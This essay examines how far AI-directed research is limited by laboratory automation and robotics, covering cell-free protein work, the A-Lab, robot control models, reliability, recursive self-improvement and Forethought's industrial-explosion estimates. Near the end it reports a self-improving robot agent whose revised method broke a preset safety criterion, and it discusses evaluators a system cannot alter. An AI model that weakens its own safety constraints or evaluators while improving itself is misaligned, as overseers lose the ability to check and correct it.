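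The record also depended on staff retesting the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the 384-well plates. The $422 mixture produced about ten times as much protein in the tubes as in the plates. The plates' tiny wells allowed the team to test thousands of mixtures, but the results were a poor guide to how much protein a mixture would make elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the team still has to show that the gains carry over to other proteins.

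Automation did not shorten the 20-hour reaction, and plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. But the six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation if all the plates in each round had incubated together, so the reaction time doesn't explain why the project took six months. Even without a faster reaction, a laboratory that lost no time on anything else could have finished about 36 times faster. It would have needed enough incubators for 146 plates and ingredients prepared in advance.

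Running more experiments at once also costs more. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. Choosing better experiments would therefore save money even if it saved no time.

### Fewer, better-chosen experiments

*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a much smaller trial that OpenAI ran with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine two-step method for copying DNA in bacteria. Scientists ran the experiments and uploaded the results. The best changes together produced 79 times as many verified copies from the same amount of DNA.

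The scientists screened only 57 variants, so this gain came much more from the choice of experiments than from their number. GPT-5 made the first step 2.6 times as efficient over five rounds, learning from each. For the second step, it proposed 13 changes in a single round, the best of which gave a 36-fold gain. The second step may have had more room for improvement, but most of the gain came from an initial idea rather than from feedback.

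The screening tests were also less reliable than they looked, because scientists ran each one only once. When they retested the eight best variants of the first step, many showed smaller effects. An AI that acts on every promising result can waste later rounds building on a chance result. Repeating each test would prevent some of this, but would use more materials and labour. Each cycle took one or two days, and the bacteria still needed time to grow into colonies that scientists could count.

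Google's Co-Scientist, an AI research system, has designed recipes for growing semiconductors one layer thick. Linford (2026), in *Google's AI runs real lab experiments that hold up*, reports that human experts followed the recipes on a semi-automated reactor and succeeded in single attempts. If experts would otherwise have needed ten attempts, a recipe that works the first time makes the project ten times faster without speeding up the reactor.

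Lila Sciences, a company that trains AI on data from its own laboratories, expects such choices to matter more than the number of experiments. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than "throughput-limited". Lila says it developed an experimental cancer treatment at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort. That figure doesn't measure how much time Lila saved, and only trials in patients can show whether the treatment works.

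### When the results are hard to interpret

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, so software can compare the pattern with the one predicted for the intended material. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

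Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Critics including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave argued that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns. The A-Lab was trying to make crystals in which each kind of atom has its own set of positions, but a known compound in which two kinds of atom share the same positions at random can produce a very similar pattern. If the critics were right, the robots had quickly made many materials that chemists already knew.

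Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Running continuously instead of 40 hours a week accounts for only about a factor of four. The chemistry in the furnaces is no faster, so the rest presumably comes from handling many samples at once and losing less time between steps. People still set the direction of the research. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras.

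The A-Lab is also installing a furnace system that will record reactions as they happen. At present, researchers see only what went in and what came out. A three-hour reaction would still take three hours, but researchers would learn more from it.

Interpreting data is also a main concern at Periodic Labs, a company founded by Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led a chemistry and materials team at Google DeepMind. According to *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by its investor a16z, the company's robots mix and heat powders in search of new superconductors and magnets. Fedus says that soon after the company set up a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could understand. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that Periodic then trained Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters, to interpret X-ray patterns. The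 model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

Fedus thinks AI can't learn enough materials science from published papers. Papers often omit important details, and two groups may do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers also rarely report failures. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), Periodic says its laboratories will supply these negative results. An AI that knows which recipes failed can avoid them in later experiments.

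### Experiments that need little handling

Some physics experiments need manual work mainly at the start. Once the sample is in the apparatus, software can change voltages and take measurements. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent study several devices made of molybdenum disulphide, a semiconductor that can form sheets one molecule thick. The agent planned, ran and analysed measurements on its own for up to six days at a time. It measured how electrons' spin affects their energy in a single layer, and mapped the electronic states of a double layer.

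The agent probably saved time because the equipment didn't have to sit idle while a person slept or worked out what to measure next. *Think Twice* doesn't list this saving separately, but it is valuable when a useful measurement takes minutes and a project needs thousands of them, each depending on earlier results.

AI systems can also divide the roles in such a laboratory among themselves. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), GPT-6 acted as the principal investigator, Claude Opus 5 managed the work, GPT-5.6 generated proposals, GPT-6 Astra ran calculations on a supercomputer, and Claude Fable 5 operated the instruments. Before the agents began, people assembled the apparatus, described what it could do, and set limits on voltage and power.

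Poltorak (2026) reports in *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* that a similar system can set up an X-ray experiment, run it and adjust it when necessary. Arun Bansil of Northeastern University and colleagues developed the system with SLAC, a national laboratory in California.

These agents can't eliminate the time a measurement takes. When random noise hides a weak signal, researchers average many readings, and halving the noise takes four times as many. A measurement that takes an hour would therefore take four hours at twice the precision, whether a person or an AI runs it. A more sensitive instrument could shorten the measurement, but someone would have to build it first.

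### Purpose-built laboratories and ordinary instruments

Ginkgo changed the laboratory to suit its machines. The company uses standard plates, and every cart has its own arm, so many samples can move at once. This works well for repeating a procedure thousands of times with different ingredients, but less well when a researcher needs an instrument that nobody has connected or a step that no machine there can do.

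Medra, a start-up near San Francisco, is instead teaching robots to use the instruments that laboratories already have. Its founder, Michelle Lee, told Nautilus in *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* that scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and that manufacturers have automated only a few hundred of them. A robot that can open the lid and press the buttons can use an ordinary centrifuge, which costs about $2,000, instead of an automated one, which costs about $80,000. Lee says the difference is mostly software.

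Medra uses general-purpose robot arms like those in car factories. Lee wants scientists to train the arms as they would a research assistant, by watching them work and telling them, for example, to push a pipette deeper. Most of Medra's gain would come from automating experiments that people now have to do by hand. Each experiment might not run any faster, and an arm that serves ten instruments can load only one at a time.

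Ordinary instruments are a problem even for the A-Lab, a laboratory built around robots. Its team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

Red Queen Bio's project provides some evidence on how well flexible robots do delicate work. Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a system that turns written instructions into robot actions and uses cameras to find the equipment. The robot and human scientists each compared the standard DNA-copying method with one of GPT-5's improved versions. Both identified the better method, with the scientists measuring a 2.39-fold improvement and the robot 2.13-fold. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did. It could compare two methods that both gave plenty of colonies, but it might have missed a rare result that a person would have found.

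The choice between a specialised automated laboratory and a general-purpose robot depends partly on how often the procedure changes. Suppose the laboratory takes 100 hours to set up and one hour per run, while the robot takes five hours to learn the procedure and two hours per run. Ten runs would take 110 hours in the laboratory and 25 with the robot, while 1,000 runs would take 1,100 and 2,005 hours respectively. An AI that kept changing its experiments in response to unexpected results would therefore often save time by using the robot.

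That advantage disappears if the robot can't do the work. Lee expects robots to need another five to ten years to match human dexterity. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that researchers were "not even close" to knowing how to replicate it.

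## What robots can do and what limits them

Goldberg's doubt is about dexterity, which depends on a robot's hands and the software that moves them. A company can send new software to all its robots in a day, but it has to design, build and test new parts to give them better hands. How quickly AI could make robots more useful therefore depends on whether their hands or their software limits them.

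### From camera images to movement

Traditional factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so they may miss a part that is a few centimetres out of place. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink. The model receives the instruction, the latest camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints. It outputs a short series of target positions for each joint and the gripper, perhaps 50 for the next second. The motors move the arm towards these targets. The model then uses new camera images to plan the next second, so the arm can follow the cup if somebody moves it.

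π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, combines a language model that can also read images with a second network called an action expert. The action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they describe a smooth movement. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory, attribute π0.5's ability to work in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms to its varied training. They report that 97.6% of its training examples were data from different robots, web images, and labels people had written for parts of tasks.

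Developers train these models on demonstrations, simulations and the robot's own trials. Many demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The model learns to predict the person's next movement. In simulation, a model can practise thousands of times without breaking anything. The robot's own trials are slower, but they show what happens after the mistakes it actually makes. A skilled demonstrator rarely drops a cup, so a model trained only on demonstrations may not have learned to pick one up off the floor.

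Some models also predict what the cameras will see next. *WorldLeague* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, calls them world-action models.

A general language model can control a robot too, by writing and revising code, as the agents in the Push-T experiment did. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks two general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every model designed specifically for robots.

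### Results in late 2026

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

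In July, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid's whole body, but Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, noted that its dexterity still lagged. Version 2.5 followed in November. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of trials and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model had never done either. The success rate for moving a hanging mug to a table rose from 29% to 75%.

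The new model also controlled humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes this as a proof of concept and notes that Google didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line.

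*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) introduces a model called VLAct and reports ten runs of each task on real robots. VLAct succeeded in 92.5% of short tasks with one arm and 72% of tasks that needed two arms to work together. It scored 82.5% on long tasks under changed conditions, but that score gives credit for each completed step, so it may have finished a smaller share of the tasks.

Results are worse when the task itself is new. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on tasks from its training data and on unfamiliar ones. Among the trained tasks, π0.5 took meat off a grill in every trial and closed a jar in 87% of trials, but never fitted a square piece onto its peg. It succeeded about 24% of the time on the unfamiliar tasks.

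Chinese companies publish many of their results on simulated benchmarks. Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports success rates of 74.5% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and 57.4% on the larger RoboCasa365. The model's biggest gains over earlier methods were on tests that combined tasks in ways it had never seen. In December, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI took first place in the simulated tests of RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, with a score of only 36.05, ahead of models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

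The best system in *WorldLeague*, Claude Fable 5.2, met every requirement on 13 of 60 simulated tasks. Playground reports that the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. A single attempt takes only about three minutes and costs about $12, so nearly all of the time and money goes to failed attempts.

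On five benchmarks that Playground tracks, the best model completed 25% of tasks at least 80% of the time in August 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. By November the figure was 43%. If progress continued at the pace of those three months, the top model would finish nine in ten of RoboDojo's hardest tasks within a year. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and most of the jump came from two models released eight days apart. Playground suspects that their developers had trained them specifically for robots, and the first round of that training may have brought larger gains than later rounds will.

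### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a laboratory procedure has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the procedure and mistakes are independent, the robot completes it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost never |
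| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

If the 96% in the Mercedes result was the success rate for each bracket, a container of 20 brackets would be entirely right only 44% of the time.

A robot that notices its mistakes can do much better. If it could always detect a failed step and try once more, its success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.99%, and it would complete 99.5% of the 50-step procedures. But some mistakes can't be undone. If half of its failures spilled the sample, it could retry only the other half, and it would complete 78% of the procedures. A robot handling rare samples therefore needs to prioritize avoiding irreversible mistakes, even if it makes more mistakes that it can retry.

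High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. A robot that succeeds in all ten trials could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 74%. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At three minutes per trial, this would take one robot 150 hours, and a single failure would mean running more trials.

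### Scarce data

Robot movements are a clear case of the missing data that Reed describes, because the internet has no large record of them. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes how Google tried to build such a record with an "arm farm", where robots practised around the clock until Google closed it.

Companies are now spending heavily on data. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours would take one robot more than 11 years to record without a break. Generalist, an American robotics company, said in 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Tom Davidson proposed a similar approach for learning jobs in general. The rise from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes is good evidence that such recordings can teach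 a robot even though its body differs from a person's.

Skills can also carry over from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after training on examples of folding only from much smaller, hobby-grade arms, as described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The model had already used the industrial arms for other tasks. Most customers still need some data of their own. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets them upload recordings from their robots and adapt a general model to the job.

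### The sim-to-real gap

Simulated practice would solve the data problem if skills learned in simulation always worked on real robots. The drop in performance on real robots is called the sim-to-real gap, and it is largest in tasks that involve physical contact, because friction and soft materials are hard to model.

For example, suppose a robot holds a half-kilogram bottle between two fingers. Friction has to support the bottle's weight of 4.9 newtons. The friction at each finger can be at most μ*N*, where *N* is the force of the squeeze and μ is the coefficient of friction, so the robot must squeeze with at least 4.9/(2μ) newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulation, a squeeze of 6 newtons is enough. If the real bottle is wet and μ is 0.3, the robot needs 8.2 newtons, so it will drop the bottle if it still squeezes with 6.

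Developers can reduce the gap between simulation and reality by varying friction, weight and lighting during simulated training, so that the model learns to cope with a range of conditions. They still have to guess which conditions will vary. Inference Magazine predicts that large simulated worlds will help much more with planning and coarse movements than with fine control.

As with new materials, a simulation can be good enough for screening even if it can't replace real trials. DoNews' *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (2026) describes a test of WALL-SS, a world model that predicts how well a robot's software will perform. Researchers compared five versions of the software on six tasks from 20 starting positions each, for a total of 600 pairs of simulated and real trials. WALL-SS preserved 89% of the real ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

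### Touch

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and can distinguish textures that differ by nanometres. Inference Magazine contrasts this with two robot hands, one with 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, with 94.

The best sensors are now better than those figures suggest. In 2024 Meta introduced Digit 360, an artificial fingertip with a tiny camera inside that films its soft surface from behind. When the fingertip touches something, the camera records how the surface changes shape at about eight million points. It can detect forces of around a thousandth of a newton. The points are pixels, so they can't be fairly compared with receptors, but a lack of measurements is no longer the main problem at the fingertip.

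Covering a whole robot hand with touch sensors is harder than covering only the fingertips. Sensors on the palm and the sides of the fingers have to bend with the hand, survive repeated use and leave room for motors and wires. The control model must also learn what the signals mean. Videos of people doing chores are the cheapest source of new training data, but they don't record how hard people press, so the model can learn little about touch from them.

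### Hand strength

An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow Dexterous Hand 4 kg, according to an article on robot dexterity quoted in Inference Magazine. Both are older designs, but they illustrate a lasting problem with electric motors, which produce less force as they get smaller. Pushing more current through them mostly produces heat.

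Engineers usually add a gearbox to increase a motor's turning force. A ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies that force by about 100 but makes the joint turn 100 times slower than the motor. It also multiplies the motor's resistance to changes in speed, as felt at the joint, by 100², or 10,000. A robot finger geared this way is strong but can't easily give way when it bumps into something, so it can break fragile objects such as glass flasks.

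Strength probably matters less in a laboratory than on a building site. A test tube weighs a few grams, and a wheeled robot could use a separate lifting arm for a gas cylinder. Tight caps and stiff valves would still be a problem.

### Wear and repair

A robot hand that closes every five seconds will close more than half a million times in a month of continuous work. Cables stretch, gears wear down and soft skins tear, and even slight wear means the hand no longer moves as its control model predicts.

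Delicate robot tools can wear out and need frequent replacement. Hospitals discard many of the instruments on the widely used da Vinci surgical robot after a fixed number of uses, often fewer than 20. The limit is partly a safety margin for operating on people, and a laboratory could accept more risk, but somebody would still have to monitor the wear and replace the parts.

How long a broken robot stays idle depends on how quickly people can repair it. Suppose a robot runs for 200 hours between breakdowns. If an on-site technician fixes it in two hours, it works 99% of the time. If it is out of service for two days because it has to wait for a technician, that falls to about 81%. Robots that could change each other's hands would avoid most of this delay, but replacing a worn cable itself requires dexterity.

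### Would better AI solve robotics?

Inference Magazine argues that today's robots couldn't do everything people do even with perfect software. Its evidence is a programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. One team is building a gripper from layers of liquid droplets that squeeze together when current flows. Another has an elastic material that contracts like a muscle but needs a very high voltage, and a third is replacing a gearbox with magnets.

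AI could propose better materials and arrangements for all of these. But simulating an artificial skin is a poor substitute for testing how it holds up after a month of hard use. The magazine concludes that good AI would reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them, so manufacturing and testing would limit how fast robots improve. This is Kelly's argument applied to robots, and it is persuasive for new hardware.

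A commenter on the article replied that AI may be able to do a great deal without new hardware. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely in hours. An AI produced by an intelligence explosion should learn at least as well, so it could immediately do whatever people can do through existing robots. The commenter recalled a video, perhaps more than ten years old, of a remotely operated robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house.

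In 2024, researchers at Stanford introduced Mobile ALOHA, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, which cost about $32,000 in total. A person moves two control arms and the robot's arms copy them. People used it to cook shrimp, push in chairs and put heavy pots in a cupboard, although each arm had only a simple two-fingered gripper and the operators couldn't feel what the grippers touched. In a small study, newcomers approached an expert's speed after five attempts.

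Surgeons perform more than two million operations a year through da Vinci robots. For most of the robot's history, it gave them almost no sense of touch, and they judged how hard they were pulling on a thread by watching the tissue move. This is strong evidence that delicate work does not require anything like 17,000 touch receptors. However, the surgeons have special instruments and long training, and human assistants prepare the robot and change its tools.

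Teleoperation puts a lower bound on what a robot's hardware can do. If a person can pipette accurately through a robot, its hands are good enough for pipetting, and an AI that fails with the same robot has a control problem. If the person fails, the hands may be inadequate, or the operator may have had a poor view or a delayed signal, in which case an AI connected directly to the robot's sensors might succeed.

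Recent results also suggest that existing hardware has been underused. Figure's success rate rose sixfold with different training data. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports that π0.5 picked up a named object and put it in the specified place in 19 of 20 trials. When the instruction called for an ingredient of ratatouille, or something to mend a mug with, it failed all 20 trials. Pigey, which adds an AI agent that reasons about the instruction, succeeded in all 40. The robot could already pick up the aubergine, but π0.5 had failed to identify it as a ratatouille ingredient.

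The commenter's argument assumes that an AI that excels at AI research would also be as quick as a person at learning to move a robot. Reed and Davidson disagree about whether it would. Alt and colleagues think "robotics" isn't a single problem that a superintelligent language model could solve, because different actions require different physical and mental abilities. They expect AI to acquire these abilities gradually as companies use it in real settings.

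Speed is another difficulty. A person catches a slipping cup within a fraction of a second, while a language model that writes code may need several seconds to respond. In Google's system at Mercedes, one model keeps track of the overall task while a faster one moves the arms and hands.

The evidence favours the commenter on tasks that people already perform through robots. Control is the larger limit on those tasks, and it is improving quickly. Inference Magazine is more likely to be right about work that people can't do through any existing robot, such as jobs that need both a strong grip and a fine sense of touch.

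### Robots that help improve robots

If control is the main gap, AI could narrow it by doing robotics research itself. At the 2026 World Robot Conference, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing described a process the company is exploring. A language model searches the research literature and writes control code, the code runs in simulation and then on a real robot, and the model uses the results to write the next version. DoNews's report on the process gives no figures for how well it works.

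Q-Planning, which DoNews also describes, leaves a robot's main control model unchanged and trains a second model on the robot's successes and failures. The second model estimates which of the main model's proposed movements will lead to success. After five rounds on two tasks that needed both arms, success rates rose from 40% to 90% on one and from 25% to 80% on the other, without new demonstrations. People still had to reset the scene and judge the outcome of every trial. The method also can't choose a movement that the main model never proposes.

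Nvidia's ASPIRE repairs a robot's control programs after failures and saves successful repairs in a library of skills. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills ASPIRE learned on short simulated tasks helped with longer ones it hadn't practised.

These systems get better at tasks, but recursive self-improvement also requires them to get better at improving. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, divides the path into five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises. The examples here imagine a laboratory robot that keeps spilling samples:

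| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Engineers plan extra training on pouring, and AI runs it |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | AI notices the spills and plans the training |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next | AI decides that the robot should also learn to open bottles |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after deployment | The robot adjusts to a new kind of bottle while working |
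| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | AI finds a better way of choosing what robots practise |

The researchers classified 491 papers, placing 75.4% at the first two levels and 5.9% at the fifth. DoNews reports that they place leading robotics work mainly at levels 2 and 3, and that level 4 work is mostly in simulation. A separate survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), likewise finds that most of the work it covers achieves self-improvement but that few systems change the improvement process itself.

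Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter test in which two versions of an improvement process start with the same robot, experience and budget. The newer version counts as an improvement only if it produces a better robot across different tasks, as judged by an evaluator the system can't alter. None of the work they surveyed passed this test.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated robot controlled by a language model that could rewrite only its own instructions. The revised instructions improved the robot's performance, even on tasks it hadn't practised. The system also changed how it revised its instructions, but repeated runs didn't establish that the new method was better. Much of what the system had learned was how to finish a task with fewer of its limited requests to the language model. The new method failed a safety criterion that the researchers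 had set in advance, because the robot touched the table in two test episodes with instructions from the new method and in none with instructions from the original.

This kind of research is slow on real robots because results vary so much from trial to trial. Suppose a software change raises a robot's success rate from 80% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 900 trials of each version. At three minutes a trial, the 1,800 trials would take 90 hours on one robot, or nine hours on ten robots that can reset their own scenes. The ten robots could complete about two rounds of software tests a day, but a new hand design would have to be built before it could be tested.

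## How much robotic ability AI-led research would need

An AI system that directs physical research needs some way to carry out experiments, but it doesn't need robots that can do everything a person can. The skill the robots need depends on the field and on how much of the work people still do. The table runs from research that needs no robots to an industry that robots run alone.

| Who does the physical work | Dexterity | Reliability | Adaptability | Repair |
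|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (software research) | None | Software restarts failed runs | AI writes new code for each experiment | People replace failed chips |
| People following AI instructions | Human hands | People notice most mistakes | People learn a new procedure in hours or days | People |
| Robots running routine experiments | Moving known containers between known places | Most runs usable, and software spots the rest | New ingredients and settings within one procedure | People |
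| Robots that set up new experiments | Connecting tubes and cables, using ordinary instruments | Dozens of steps in a row without a ruinous mistake | Learning a new procedure from instructions and a few tries | Robots clear jams and replace worn parts |
| Robots that build and maintain chips, power plants and other robots | Everything from heavy construction to fine assembly | Months of work without damage to costly equipment | Coping with building sites, weather and unplanned faults | Robots mend every machine, including each other, and make the parts |

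### Which fields need which robots

People already have the manual skill to carry out an AI's instructions, so when they do the physical work, AI-led research surpasses human-led research if the AI chooses better experiments. In the work on the DNA-copying method, for example, Red Queen Bio's scientists carried out the experiments for GPT-5.

Robots can run routine experiments even if they break down fairly often, as long as somebody is there to fix them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 robots running around the clock, each breaks down once every 200 hours, and a repair takes two hours. That makes 84 breakdowns and 168 hours of repair work a week, which four or five technicians could handle.

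Working without people is much harder. Ten of the same robots would have only a 4% chance of getting through a 64-hour weekend without a breakdown. For a 90% chance, they would have to break down one-thirtieth as often, or fix 29 out of 30 faults themselves. A robot that can set up an unfamiliar experiment would probably be fairly good at repairs too, because both involve undoing connectors and working out why a pump won't start.

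The chip production loop would require the most robotic ability. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that robots in this loop would even mine and transport the raw materials.

The next table gives the minimum robotic help with which AI-led research could overtake human-led research, and the help it would probably need to get far ahead. The entries are judgements, since nobody has run these comparisons.

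| Field | To pass human-led research | To get far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and AI software | No robots | No robots, but enough computing power |
| Chemical recipes, proteins and new materials | People following AI instructions | Robots running routine experiments |
| Exploratory biology and new instruments | People following AI instructions | Robots that set up new experiments |
| Chip manufacturing, power and robot hardware | People following AI instructions | Robots that build and maintain factories |
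| Ageing and long drug trials | People following AI instructions | A faster test, which robots alone can't supply |

### An illustration: one robot and one technician

This illustration uses made-up figures. A robot works at half a technician's speed but for 120 hours a week instead of 40. Only 80% of its runs are usable, while all of the technician's are. An AI chooses the robot's experiments twice as well as a human researcher chooses the technician's, so each usable run is worth two. The robot's output of useful results, compared with the technician's, is

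0.5 × 3 × 0.8 × 2 = 2.4.

| Factor | Value | Result if the robot only matched the technician on this factor | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 4.8 | Up to the speed of the instruments |
| Hours | 3 | 0.8 | Up to 4.2, for a robot that never stops |
| Usable runs | 0.8 | 3.0 | Up to 1 |
| Choice of experiments | 2 | 1.2 | No fixed limit |

The robot's long hours matter most here, because without them it would produce less than the technician. Those hours can't grow much further, so large gains beyond 2.4 would have to come from faster handling, better choices or more robots.

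The result changes if each experiment has to wait for a slow process. Suppose cells need 20 days to grow, the technician's handling adds three days, and each experiment depends on the one before. The robot works half as fast but for three times as long each day, so its handling takes two days and each experiment takes 22 days instead of 23. Because a fifth of its runs fail, however, it needs 27.5 days on average for each usable result, and it would be slower than the technician if both needed the same number of experiments. It is about 1.7 times as fast overall, almost entirely because choosing experiments better means it needs fewer of them.

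### AI-directed human labour

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole physical economy. It predicts that AI will first direct human workers, then run factories in which robots build more robots, and eventually use very small machines that can copy themselves quickly.

In the period of AI-directed labour, workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch what they do and give them advice as they work. The AI could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories. This requires no new robots, so it could begin early. Forethought estimates that it would raise physical output about tenfold:

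| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times |
| More manual workers, as office workers change jobs | 2 times |
| Total | About 10 times |

Two studies that Forethought cites give some support to the estimate for individual workers. Workers three standard deviations above average, or roughly the top one in 700, were 1.6 times as productive as the average worker in one study and 1.9 times in the other. The estimate assumes that AI could bring nearly everyone to that level or higher.

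Forethought's factor of 3 for better-run organisations looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examined the same gap in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* and found that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output than an average one from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management, so closing that part would raise an average factory's output by about 15%. Replacing 3 with 1.15 lowers Forethought's total from about 10 to 4.6.

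Extra workers also need equipment. Doubling the number of technicians in a laboratory does little if they all have to queue for one microscope.

People might refuse to work this way. Forethought accepts that higher productivity could mean less freedom, and that progress would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. But it offers no evidence on how many workers would agree to constant monitoring. Laboratories may have less trouble than most workplaces, because technicians already follow detailed written procedures and record what they do.

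### Two estimates of the first robot doubling

AI-directed human labour reaches a limit because people can work only so fast and can't be manufactured. Robots could remove that limit once they could do all the work of making robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion and measures its speed by the robot doubling time, which is how long a robot-run industry takes to double its stock of robots and other productive machines. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

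Forethought estimates the first doubling in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. One way is to ask how long factories take to produce their own value:

doubling time = value of the capital / value added each year.

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. The essay mistakenly prints both figures in billions instead of trillions, but this doesn't affect the doubling time. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official data, gives $5,464 billion for the capital, and Opportimes (2026) gives $2,650 billion for the value added.

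Forethought then supposes that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as productive, and concludes that the doubling time would be a year or less. This guess about management accounts for most of the reduction from two years to one.

The two-year starting estimate leaves out compounding and wear. New factories would help to build the next ones, so with continuous reinvestment the capital would grow at 2,650/5,464, or 48.5% a year, and double in about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years, close to the original two. Two larger problems remain. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and buildings from other industries, whose capital would have to double too. Also, most factories make goods that can't be used to build a factory. According to NIST's *U.S. Production*, machinery accounted for $141 billion of the $2.9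 trillion of value that American manufacturing added in 2025, or about 5%.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times the hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

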